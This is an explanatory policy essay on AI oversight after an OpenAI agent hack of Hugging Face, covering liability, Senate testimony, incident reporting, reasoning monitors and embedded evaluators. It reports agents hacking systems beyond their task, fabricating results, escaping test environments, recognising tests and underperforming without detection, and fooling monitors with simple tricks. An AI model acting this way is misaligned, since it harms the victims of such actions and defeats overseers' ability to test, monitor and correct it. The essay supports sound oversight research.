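Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the debate focuses too much on the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced their new research organisation, they describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, so that human institutions set the pace of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the basis for this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

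Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They assume that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, controlling a few developers cannot be the main defence, because someone will eventually have a dangerous model anyway. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. They criticise some of the industry's strongest opponents for treating slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

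At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. This simple precaution would have worked regardless of which model the attacker used or what the law required of its developer.

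Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively. Resilience at that scale probably needs public funding, and it puts the cost of defence on potential victims, which Bonta objects to. Resilience also works better against some harms than others, because a utility can change its passwords in an afternoon but a country cannot quickly prepare for a new pathogen.

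The argument for resilience is strongest against plans that put nearly all the effort into restricting a handful of models. It doesn't succeed as an argument against all oversight, and Kapoor and colleagues do not offer it as one. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they want better evidence about AI's progress and effects, which disclosure rules could help supply.

### Liability instead of regulation

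Hawley prefers to let victims sue. "If you break it, you pay for it," the senator told the hearing. Liability is attractive when the science is young because no official has to decide in advance which safety measures work. Developers know they will pay for any damage and can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Senators from both parties argued that liability would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

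In the example above, a developer that had to pay for the whole $100 billion accident would save $1 billion in expected damages by waiting. This exceeds the $400 million cost of delay, so the developer would wait even if its rival did not. Full liability would solve the problem of harm to outsiders and remove most of the danger from the race without a regulator.

Existing law already offers victims some recourse. Ohm told senators that they might sue under product-liability law or for negligence, which requires proving that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices could also apply. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law", and noted that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an autonomous agent did the hacking. He urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents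 that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then have to prove harm and cause, but not carelessness. Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that consumers could sue AI developers after an agent's cyberattack.

Some members of Congress favor making AI developers liable. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have put forward a bill that would make developers civilly and criminally liable for their agents' hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as introduced, but a day later LaCasse described it as planned. Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House on this, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has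 also proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan evidently sees lawsuits as an addition to regulation.

#### The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company broke California's anti-hacking law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case appears to be the first public one that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

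A California law in force since 1 January 2026 helps LASST by stopping a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until the attack was over. The law may not be enough, because removing one defence does not prove knowledge, which is the kind of difficulty Ohm described.

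The case is also a poor test of "you pay for it", because LASST is seeking an injunction rather than money. The injunction would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without authorisation. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, is not a party, so LASST has to base its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. Bonta and the four advocacy groups are also asking for injunctions. In effect, these plaintiffs want judges to do some of a regulator's work, although courts lack a regulator's staff and technical knowledge.

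#### Where damages fail

Lawsuits are better suited to harm with an identifiable victim than to a catastrophe, where the legal system could fail. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) cites an NPR count of more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, all filed before a new set of cases over a mass shooting in Canada. Those plaintiffs can name the person who was hurt and the product that person used.

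A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $20 billion. An accident that costs $21 billion would bankrupt it, as would one that costs $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Waiting now saves it 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the $400 million cost of delay, so it releases the model even under strict liability. The less money a company has, the less the threat of damages would deter it.

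Insurance normally fills this gap. An insurer with enough money to cover the loss would charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage. But according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. This warning is not an actuarial finding, since a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, but it casts doubt on the hope that insurers will police the industry.

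Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. If they could do so in only 30% of cases, even a developer with unlimited funds would expect to save only $300 million in damages by waiting, so it would again release the model. Proof could be very difficult after a serious attack, because an agent can work through other people's servers and a criminal can use a stolen or openly published model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held most of the records that identified the attacker. A duty to keep such records and report incidents would make lawsuits more effective, but it would itself be a form of regulation.

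## What researchers of deception and evaluation ask of Congress

At the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026, three people who study misbehaving AI models told senators what they thought the government should do about such models. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, Chris Painter is president of METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project. The other two witnesses, Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette, spoke mostly about liability and the security of utilities.

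Hobbhahn, Painter's organisation and Kokotajlo all want outsiders to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Kokotajlo went further and asked the government to slow the companies down.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR does not regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, because it had already recorded 44 cases in which big developers' agents did something their users did not want, escaped a test environment or fabricated results.

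Access to models and training data matters because a transcript shows what an agent did but often not why. An investigator who can run the model could give it the same task a hundred times with one detail changed, such as making the task solvable, and see whether it still cheats. Testing versions from different stages of training could show when the model started cheating, which the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

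METR addressed these requests to companies. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) emphasizes giving policymakers "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". A law that did this would have to settle questions that METR and a willing company can work out between themselves, such as which incidents are serious enough and who chooses the investigator.

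Kokotajlo was blunter about the limits of the voluntary approach. His spoken testimony, later published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), compared METR to someone invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and forbidden to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Another AI incident became public on 4 September, nine days after METR published its report, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks.

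The White House moved towards incident reporting shortly after the hearing. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The White House's AI task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned a Pentagon official to design a process for it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Congress has not passed a law to back this requirement.

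Somebody in government would also have to understand the reports. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, point out that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and bring in groups like METR. Liu reported a more modest request from Gaudette, on behalf of the victims, for a clearer federal point of contact for utilities under attack.

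### Testing during development and internal use

Hobbhahn asked Congress to require embedded evaluations while a company develops a model and while it uses the model internally, according to Roll Call. Frontier developers would have to let outside testers work inside their companies long before release. A test just before release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model was never meant for release. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes a brief test from outside less informative.

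Even testers working inside the company can be misled by a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research argues in *All Governances Papers* that testers therefore need "white-box" access, the ability to examine and alter a model's internal workings. A tester who sees only text can notice the model's suspicion only if the model writes it down. Otherwise, the tester has to look for the internal activity that corresponds to the suspicion, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result was probably too flattering. This method is imperfect because suppressing one pattern can disturb others, but testers cannot use it at all without white-box access.

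Hobbhahn's case for starting early also depends on how fast models improve inside companies. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. It also reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The speedups come from one narrow task, and the 26% figure depends on what counts as leading. But if these figures are even roughly right, a model could do a lot of consequential work between the end of its training and its release.

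Five days before the hearing, Painter's colleague Cotra (2026) argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether the investigators were competent.

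Cotra's approach differs from a simple duty to admit testers because the law would have to specify what investigators may publish as well as what they may see. An auditor who confirms that a company followed a vague safety plan has confirmed very little, and if the findings stay private, nobody else can tell how little was confirmed. Companies would resist on grounds of trade secrecy, sometimes with good reason. METR itself did not publish the prompts and code it used for its Hugging Face report.

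### Readable reasoning and monitoring

Hobbhahn also wants developers to monitor models more closely during training, testing and deployment, and to preserve people's ability to inspect the reasoning that models write out. Kokotajlo made no separate request about reasoning, but he told senators that reading a model's chain of thought had given researchers a decent understanding of the model for a few years, and that this "golden era" seemed to be ending.

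When senators asked what could replace it, Hobbhahn mentioned training other models to interpret reasoning that people can't follow, and called this "a very brittle solution". People would then have to trust the interpreting models too.

Competition may make the problem worse, because a developer that found a cheaper or more capable design without readable reasoning would have a strong incentive to use it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* therefore recommends minimum standards for how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and a way to verify that companies comply.

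Such a standard would be hard to write. If the law only required reasoning in plain English, a company could train its model to write tidy explanations that omit misbehaviour, much as the misapplied penalty in Google's training run taught a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. A better standard would measure how often the reasoning reveals misbehaviour that the tester already knows about. For example, a tester could leave the answers to a task where the model can find them, then count how often the model copies them and how often its reasoning mentions the copying. If the model copied the answers 200 times and mentioned it 170 times, a monitor that reads only the reasoning could catch at most 85% of the cases. Congress could require companies to report that percentage now, without deciding what percentage is good enough.

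Apollo could gain customers from a legal duty to monitor models, since its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) advertises for a product engineer in monitoring. This commercial interest is a reason to check the details of its proposals, though people without such an interest also worry about the decline in readable reasoning.

### Slowing automated AI research

Kokotajlo's second recommendation was to move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

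He was worried about companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and Hobbhahn thought it could happen within two years. Kokotajlo expected an automated company to run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would depend on the agents' own explanations to know what was happening. The timing and scale are forecasts, but the Hugging Face incident supports part of this, since the agents knew that they were acting outside their task and carried on.

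The proposal would cut the share of a company's chips used for research from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%. But a limit on the share does not limit the total. If, for illustration, a company's stock of chips doubled every year, 10% of it would match today's research computing in a little over two years, and better algorithms could shorten that further. A fixed percentage would therefore slow research only temporarily. A longer slowdown would need a limit on the absolute amount of research computing or a percentage that kept falling.

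Enforcement would also require someone to decide what counts as research. A training run that makes a model more reliable might serve customers, improve safety and help develop the next generation of models, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify it in whatever way favored them.

Kokotajlo suggested judging the policy by its results. If companies were slowing down, the trend in research automation would bend downwards, and people could tell real restraint from public relations. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, while Kokotajlo told senators that the companies had not yet slowed down meaningfully. Both statements could be true, but outsiders currently lack the data to say how much the reported slowdowns mattered.

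### How the requests compare

The table combines the witnesses' remarks with METR's requests to companies. "None reported" means published remarks and press accounts contain no request, though the witness may still favour the measure.

| Measure | Hobbhahn | Painter and METR | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | None reported | Companies should track incidents and investigate the worst | Much more transparency, including about incidents METR could not study |
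| Outside access | Required embedded evaluations | Ability to run the models involved and analyse training data | Criticised METR's six-day limit |
| Visibility into internal deployment | Evaluation and monitoring before release | METR reviews internal models where companies agree | Transparency across the industry |
| Government expertise | None reported | None reported | Wants the government to intervene, names no agency |
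| Research funding | None reported | None reported | Companies could shift computing power to safety research |
| Limits on automated AI research | Warned about it, no limit reported | None reported | Cut its share of computing from about half to, for example, 10% |

The three agree strongly on access, unsurprisingly, because two of them run or represent organisations that need it to do their work. They say the least about government expertise, although most of the other measures would work badly without it. For example, an agency that received a report on a model's internal workings would need staff who could understand it.

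### Earlier proposals and the bills that followed

Most of these ideas had reached Congress before 2026. In December 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Senate forum that developers should have to prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Because "safe" was too vague a requirement, he proposed starting with "red lines" such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). A system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately.

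Taken literally, Russell's rule would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product whose copies took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would have done little about the research model, which was never on the market. The later emphasis on internal use covers such models.

In a warning to the Senate's AI forum, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, predicted that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current technical understanding would result in a loss of control.

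Several proposals from 2024 were closer to what Hobbhahn and METR now want. In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) collected examples of systems, including game-playing ones, that had learned to deceive. They recommended strict risk assessment for systems capable of deception and more funding for research on detecting it. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) called for evaluations throughout a system's life, including before internal deployment, and for linking the results to incident databases. A government could then check whether a test predicts incidents, and should drop the test if models that pass it cause as many incidents as models that fail.

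Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Her recommendations included transparency requirements, research on measuring AI, outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They cover the two rows of the table that are nearly empty for the 2026 witnesses.

Some of this has since entered a bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the definition of these incidents includes "scheming behavior", a term researchers use, and the department would have to start its evaluations within 90 days of enactment.

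The annual defence bill that the House passed in December 2025 also contains measures that Apollo Research had asked for. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, as Apollo's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains. Apollo had recommended that the military test models for scheming and compare the results with failure rates set in advance. Apollo may not have caused the provision, which also matches a priority in the White House's AI plan. These rules apply only to models the military uses, so they create no general duty for developers.

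Russell had also suggested that every copy of an open model contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. The bill may resemble Russell's idea only by coincidence. It is easier to carry out, because anyone who holds an open model's weights could remove the code he proposed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch.

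The most restrictive proposals also have sponsors in Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which is close to what Bourgon's warning implies. The SAFE AI Act, which would limit the pace of development, is the closest of the main federal bills to Kokotajlo's position.

### Whether deceptive models call for more testing or for limits

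If a model can fool its testers, requiring more tests could just produce more false reassurance. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) draws the strongest conclusion from this. It proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods far better than people do, because testing cannot safely establish that such an agent is harmless. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, but if the test gives it no real chance, the agent may notice and behave well until it has one.

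Today's models are not that capable, but a weaker version of the problem already applies to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is a schemer, and that a good test exposes 80% of schemers and never flags an honest model. If a model passes, the chance that it is a schemer falls from 10% to about 2%. But if schemers recognise the test nine times in ten and behave perfectly whenever they do, the test exposes only 8% of them. A pass then lowers the chance from 10% to just over 9%, so the public learns almost nothing from the company's certificate.

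In both versions of the example, a model that fails is certainly a schemer, so a failed test is as informative as it was before. Testing is therefore useful even if models deceive, and Congress could require tests as grounds for stopping a model without treating a pass as grounds for releasing one. White-box access would also make it harder for schemers to hide, which would restore some of the value of a pass.

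Advocates of testing can also argue that the danger does not yet make a ban the only option. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR reviewed companies' internal models and concluded that agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going against a serious investigation. But that review covered the first half of 2026, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor. Apollo has made testing current models its second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Lawmakers who rely on testing therefore have to accept that results go out of date quickly.

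Sanders and Casar propose a ban on systems that surpass people. Enforcing it would require testing whether a system does, and a model that deceives testers could underperform on purpose. An opinion piece in Common Dreams suggests that Congress should also restrict what agents may do in the real world, whatever it decides about how intelligent they can be. Those restrictions would be easier to write into law, but agents might not stay within them, since OpenAI's agents got onto the internet even though they were supposed to stay off it.

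Limits on computing power avoid most of this problem, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can hide the number of chips used to train it. An inspector would still need the company's records to know what the chips were used for. Kokotajlo's proposal therefore also depends on the kind of access that Hobbhahn and METR want. Congress could require that access first, without deciding whether a slowdown should follow.

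## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

While Congress considered whether to require outside access, Anthropic and OpenAI began working out their own terms. In the autumn of 2026, they brought in embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access close to an employee's. Both companies chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily.

### Why a test before release is not enough

When Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it had three days, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a 200-fold improvement. But in 41% to 51% of samples Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, with so much suspicion and so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. (Alignment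 is how far a model pursues what its developer intends.)

More days of testing would not have addressed harm during internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model starting a rogue deployment inside the company or tampering with its successor.

The risk also depends on what the company has built around the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An outside tester could have studied GPT-5.6 Sol for months without finding that out.

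Training can also hide signs of scheming. Charnock and colleagues warn that these signs can increase midway through training and then disappear because the model has learned to describe its plans innocently. In one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a tester with only the last checkpoint would see the higher rate without knowing that it had risen.

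Tests before release are still worth doing because they are cheap, need only ordinary access to the model, and cover the version that customers will use. They probably work best for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of pathogens, but even those tests have become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors designed to catch this.

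### How embedded evaluation works

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies in small teams. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI came next. Since October, six METR employees have had equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months.

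OpenAI signed agreements with three other evaluators at the same time: METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour, and access to researchers who can explain them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give them employee-level access.

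The complaint has merit, because an evaluator who sees only selected checkpoints may never learn about a problem in the others. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators get whatever they ask for by default. A developer could refuse only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

#### The four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This partly answers Cotra's objection that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to check, because a developer would have to commit to a precise claim before the evaluators began.

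Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that every safety case must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Apollo's own claims are about subversion, which means any attempt by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
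2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

To check the first claim, evaluators could randomly sample training tasks and see whether a model can score well on them by cheating. They would also test several checkpoints and look for mistakes in how the developer assigned rewards. Charnock and colleagues report one such mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, much like the mistake in Google's training run.

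The second claim is the closest to ordinary testing, and evaluation awareness weakens it in the same way. But evaluators inside a company can check how well its tests work. Anthropic had a model, "Hacker-Opus", that sought rewards and was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The company's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. An evaluator with a few models like this, whose faults are already known, could measure how many of them a developer's tests catch.

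The third claim is impossible to prove because it includes the word "never", though a single counterexample would disprove it. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the company has 10 million such records, there could still be about 10,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the records are complete and that the evaluator recognises every attempt. In March, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed all agent traffic outside its Claude Code tool, as well as calls to subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

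The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If a reader catches only 80% of attempts, there could still have been about 12,500 attempts behind the same 3,000 clean records. METR found that letting monitors see a model's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%, so the fourth claim is worth defending, but the monitors still missed an average of 20% of attempts. At Anthropic, basic tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when METR warned them about the attack.

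All four claims could be true of a dangerous model. When Claude Mythos 5 deceived real people in the UK test, for example, it was not obviously trying to subvert Anthropic. The claims also do not cover a terrorist who asks an obedient model for help. A law that copied Apollo's list would need to add other claims.

#### What evaluators may publish

Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency".

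Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor has been off for a month, Apollo can look into the claim but cannot yet publish it.

At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require cuts to some sensitive findings. These terms are better than those for the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR had to reassure readers on the first page of its report that OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

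Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report in detail at least every three months, and the developer to respond publicly. They also want a fixed procedure for escalating serious findings. METR's account of its March pilot does not describe one. An evaluator would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in the worst cases to a government agency. At present, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but cannot force the company to stop what it is doing.

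#### How long evaluators stay

A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end just as the evaluators begin to understand what they are seeing. Companies also change their models and monitors so often that a clean report can be out of date within weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a permanent presence, as in some other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator has examiners permanently on site at the largest banks.

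Nuclear plant inspectors work for the government, and the plant cannot ask them to leave. An evaluator who spends years in an AI company's office at the company's invitation may adopt its point of view. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's coworkers who have never worked on site should review the findings from time to time.

### What each level of access reveals and costs

Before 2026, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that evaluators need deeper access to find hidden risks, and examined how they could get it remotely without exposing a company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think deep access is often safer on site, because an attacker who stole a remote evaluator's password could take the weights or plant a hidden fault in the model. The table lists the main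 levels of access.

| Access | What it can reveal | Cost in secrecy and security |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often the finished model misbehaves in tests | Low |
| Written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | The model's full abilities, and suspicions that it writes down | A thief could use an unfiltered version to cause harm |
| Model internals | Suspicions that the model does not write down | Theft of weights, removal of safeguards or hidden tampering |
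| Checkpoints and training records | When a bad tendency appeared, and whether training rewarded it | Exposes training methods, which rivals would value highly |
| Live systems, documents and staff | Gaps in monitoring, and differences between policy and practice | Evaluators learn unrelated secrets, staff lose time, and courts may demand the records |

Developers can grant these levels of access in any order. Evaluators can interview the person who runs the monitoring system without having access to the weights, and may learn more about how the next accident might happen than they would from a month studying the model's internals. In the March pilot, changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different tool, so most of it was likely to escape monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems.

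Sharing training records with evaluators may do companies less harm than they fear, because the records are sensitive mainly in bulk. An evaluator could inspect a sample on a company laptop without taking any records away. Evaluators can also test checkpoints while training continues, so testing need not delay a release.

The legal risk is harder to avoid. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that lets evaluators document its failures may likewise be creating evidence for future plaintiffs, while a rival that keeps evaluators out avoids this risk. This is an argument for requiring all developers to grant access, which would remove the advantage of refusing.

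Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a test loses its value if the developer learns the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Keeping the questions secret is harder when the evaluator works inside the company. A company laptop protects the developer's secrets from the evaluator, but it may also let the developer see what the evaluator is about to test.

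An evaluator could protect trade secrets by examining everything and reporting only the conclusion, as Apollo Research has recommended for training records. More companies would probably accept this than Cotra's plan to publish as much evidence as possible. But readers would have to trust the evaluator, because they could not check the conclusion themselves.

### Who picks, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

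For now, developers choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Even an unpaid evaluator, as METR was in the Hugging Face investigation, can fear losing access as much as a paid one fears losing a client.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Support is fairly broad, with signatories including Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants to slow AI research down, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the debate puts too much weight on the models. Under the letter's conditions, developers may not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie any payment to their findings. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work and be able to speak directly to the board. They also need protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering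 report.

Some of the new arrangements fit these conditions better than others. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has less reason than a research nonprofit to publish something that would put customers off the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

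Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is a different case because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

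Evaluators have their own rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for example, keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. This rule addresses the conflict of an employee who owns shares, but not that of an organisation that needs the company's goodwill. In January 2026, Apollo announced on its blog that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of business that can make a profit but also commits to a public purpose.

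#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors comes from factories in India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator.

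Over two years, the economists and the regulator ran a trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (tiny airborne particles). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response to the more honest reports, plants cut their pollution by about 28% compared with those under the old system.

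The result is strong evidence that how auditors get their work affects whether they tell the truth. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because plants in the new system got random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat checks all at once. Legislators who adopted only the central fund could not assume the same improvement.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI. Congress could charge every frontier developer a fee and have a public body use the money to pay evaluators, so their income wouldn't depend on pleasing the companies they examine. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could keep out unqualified ones, but a licensed evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it.

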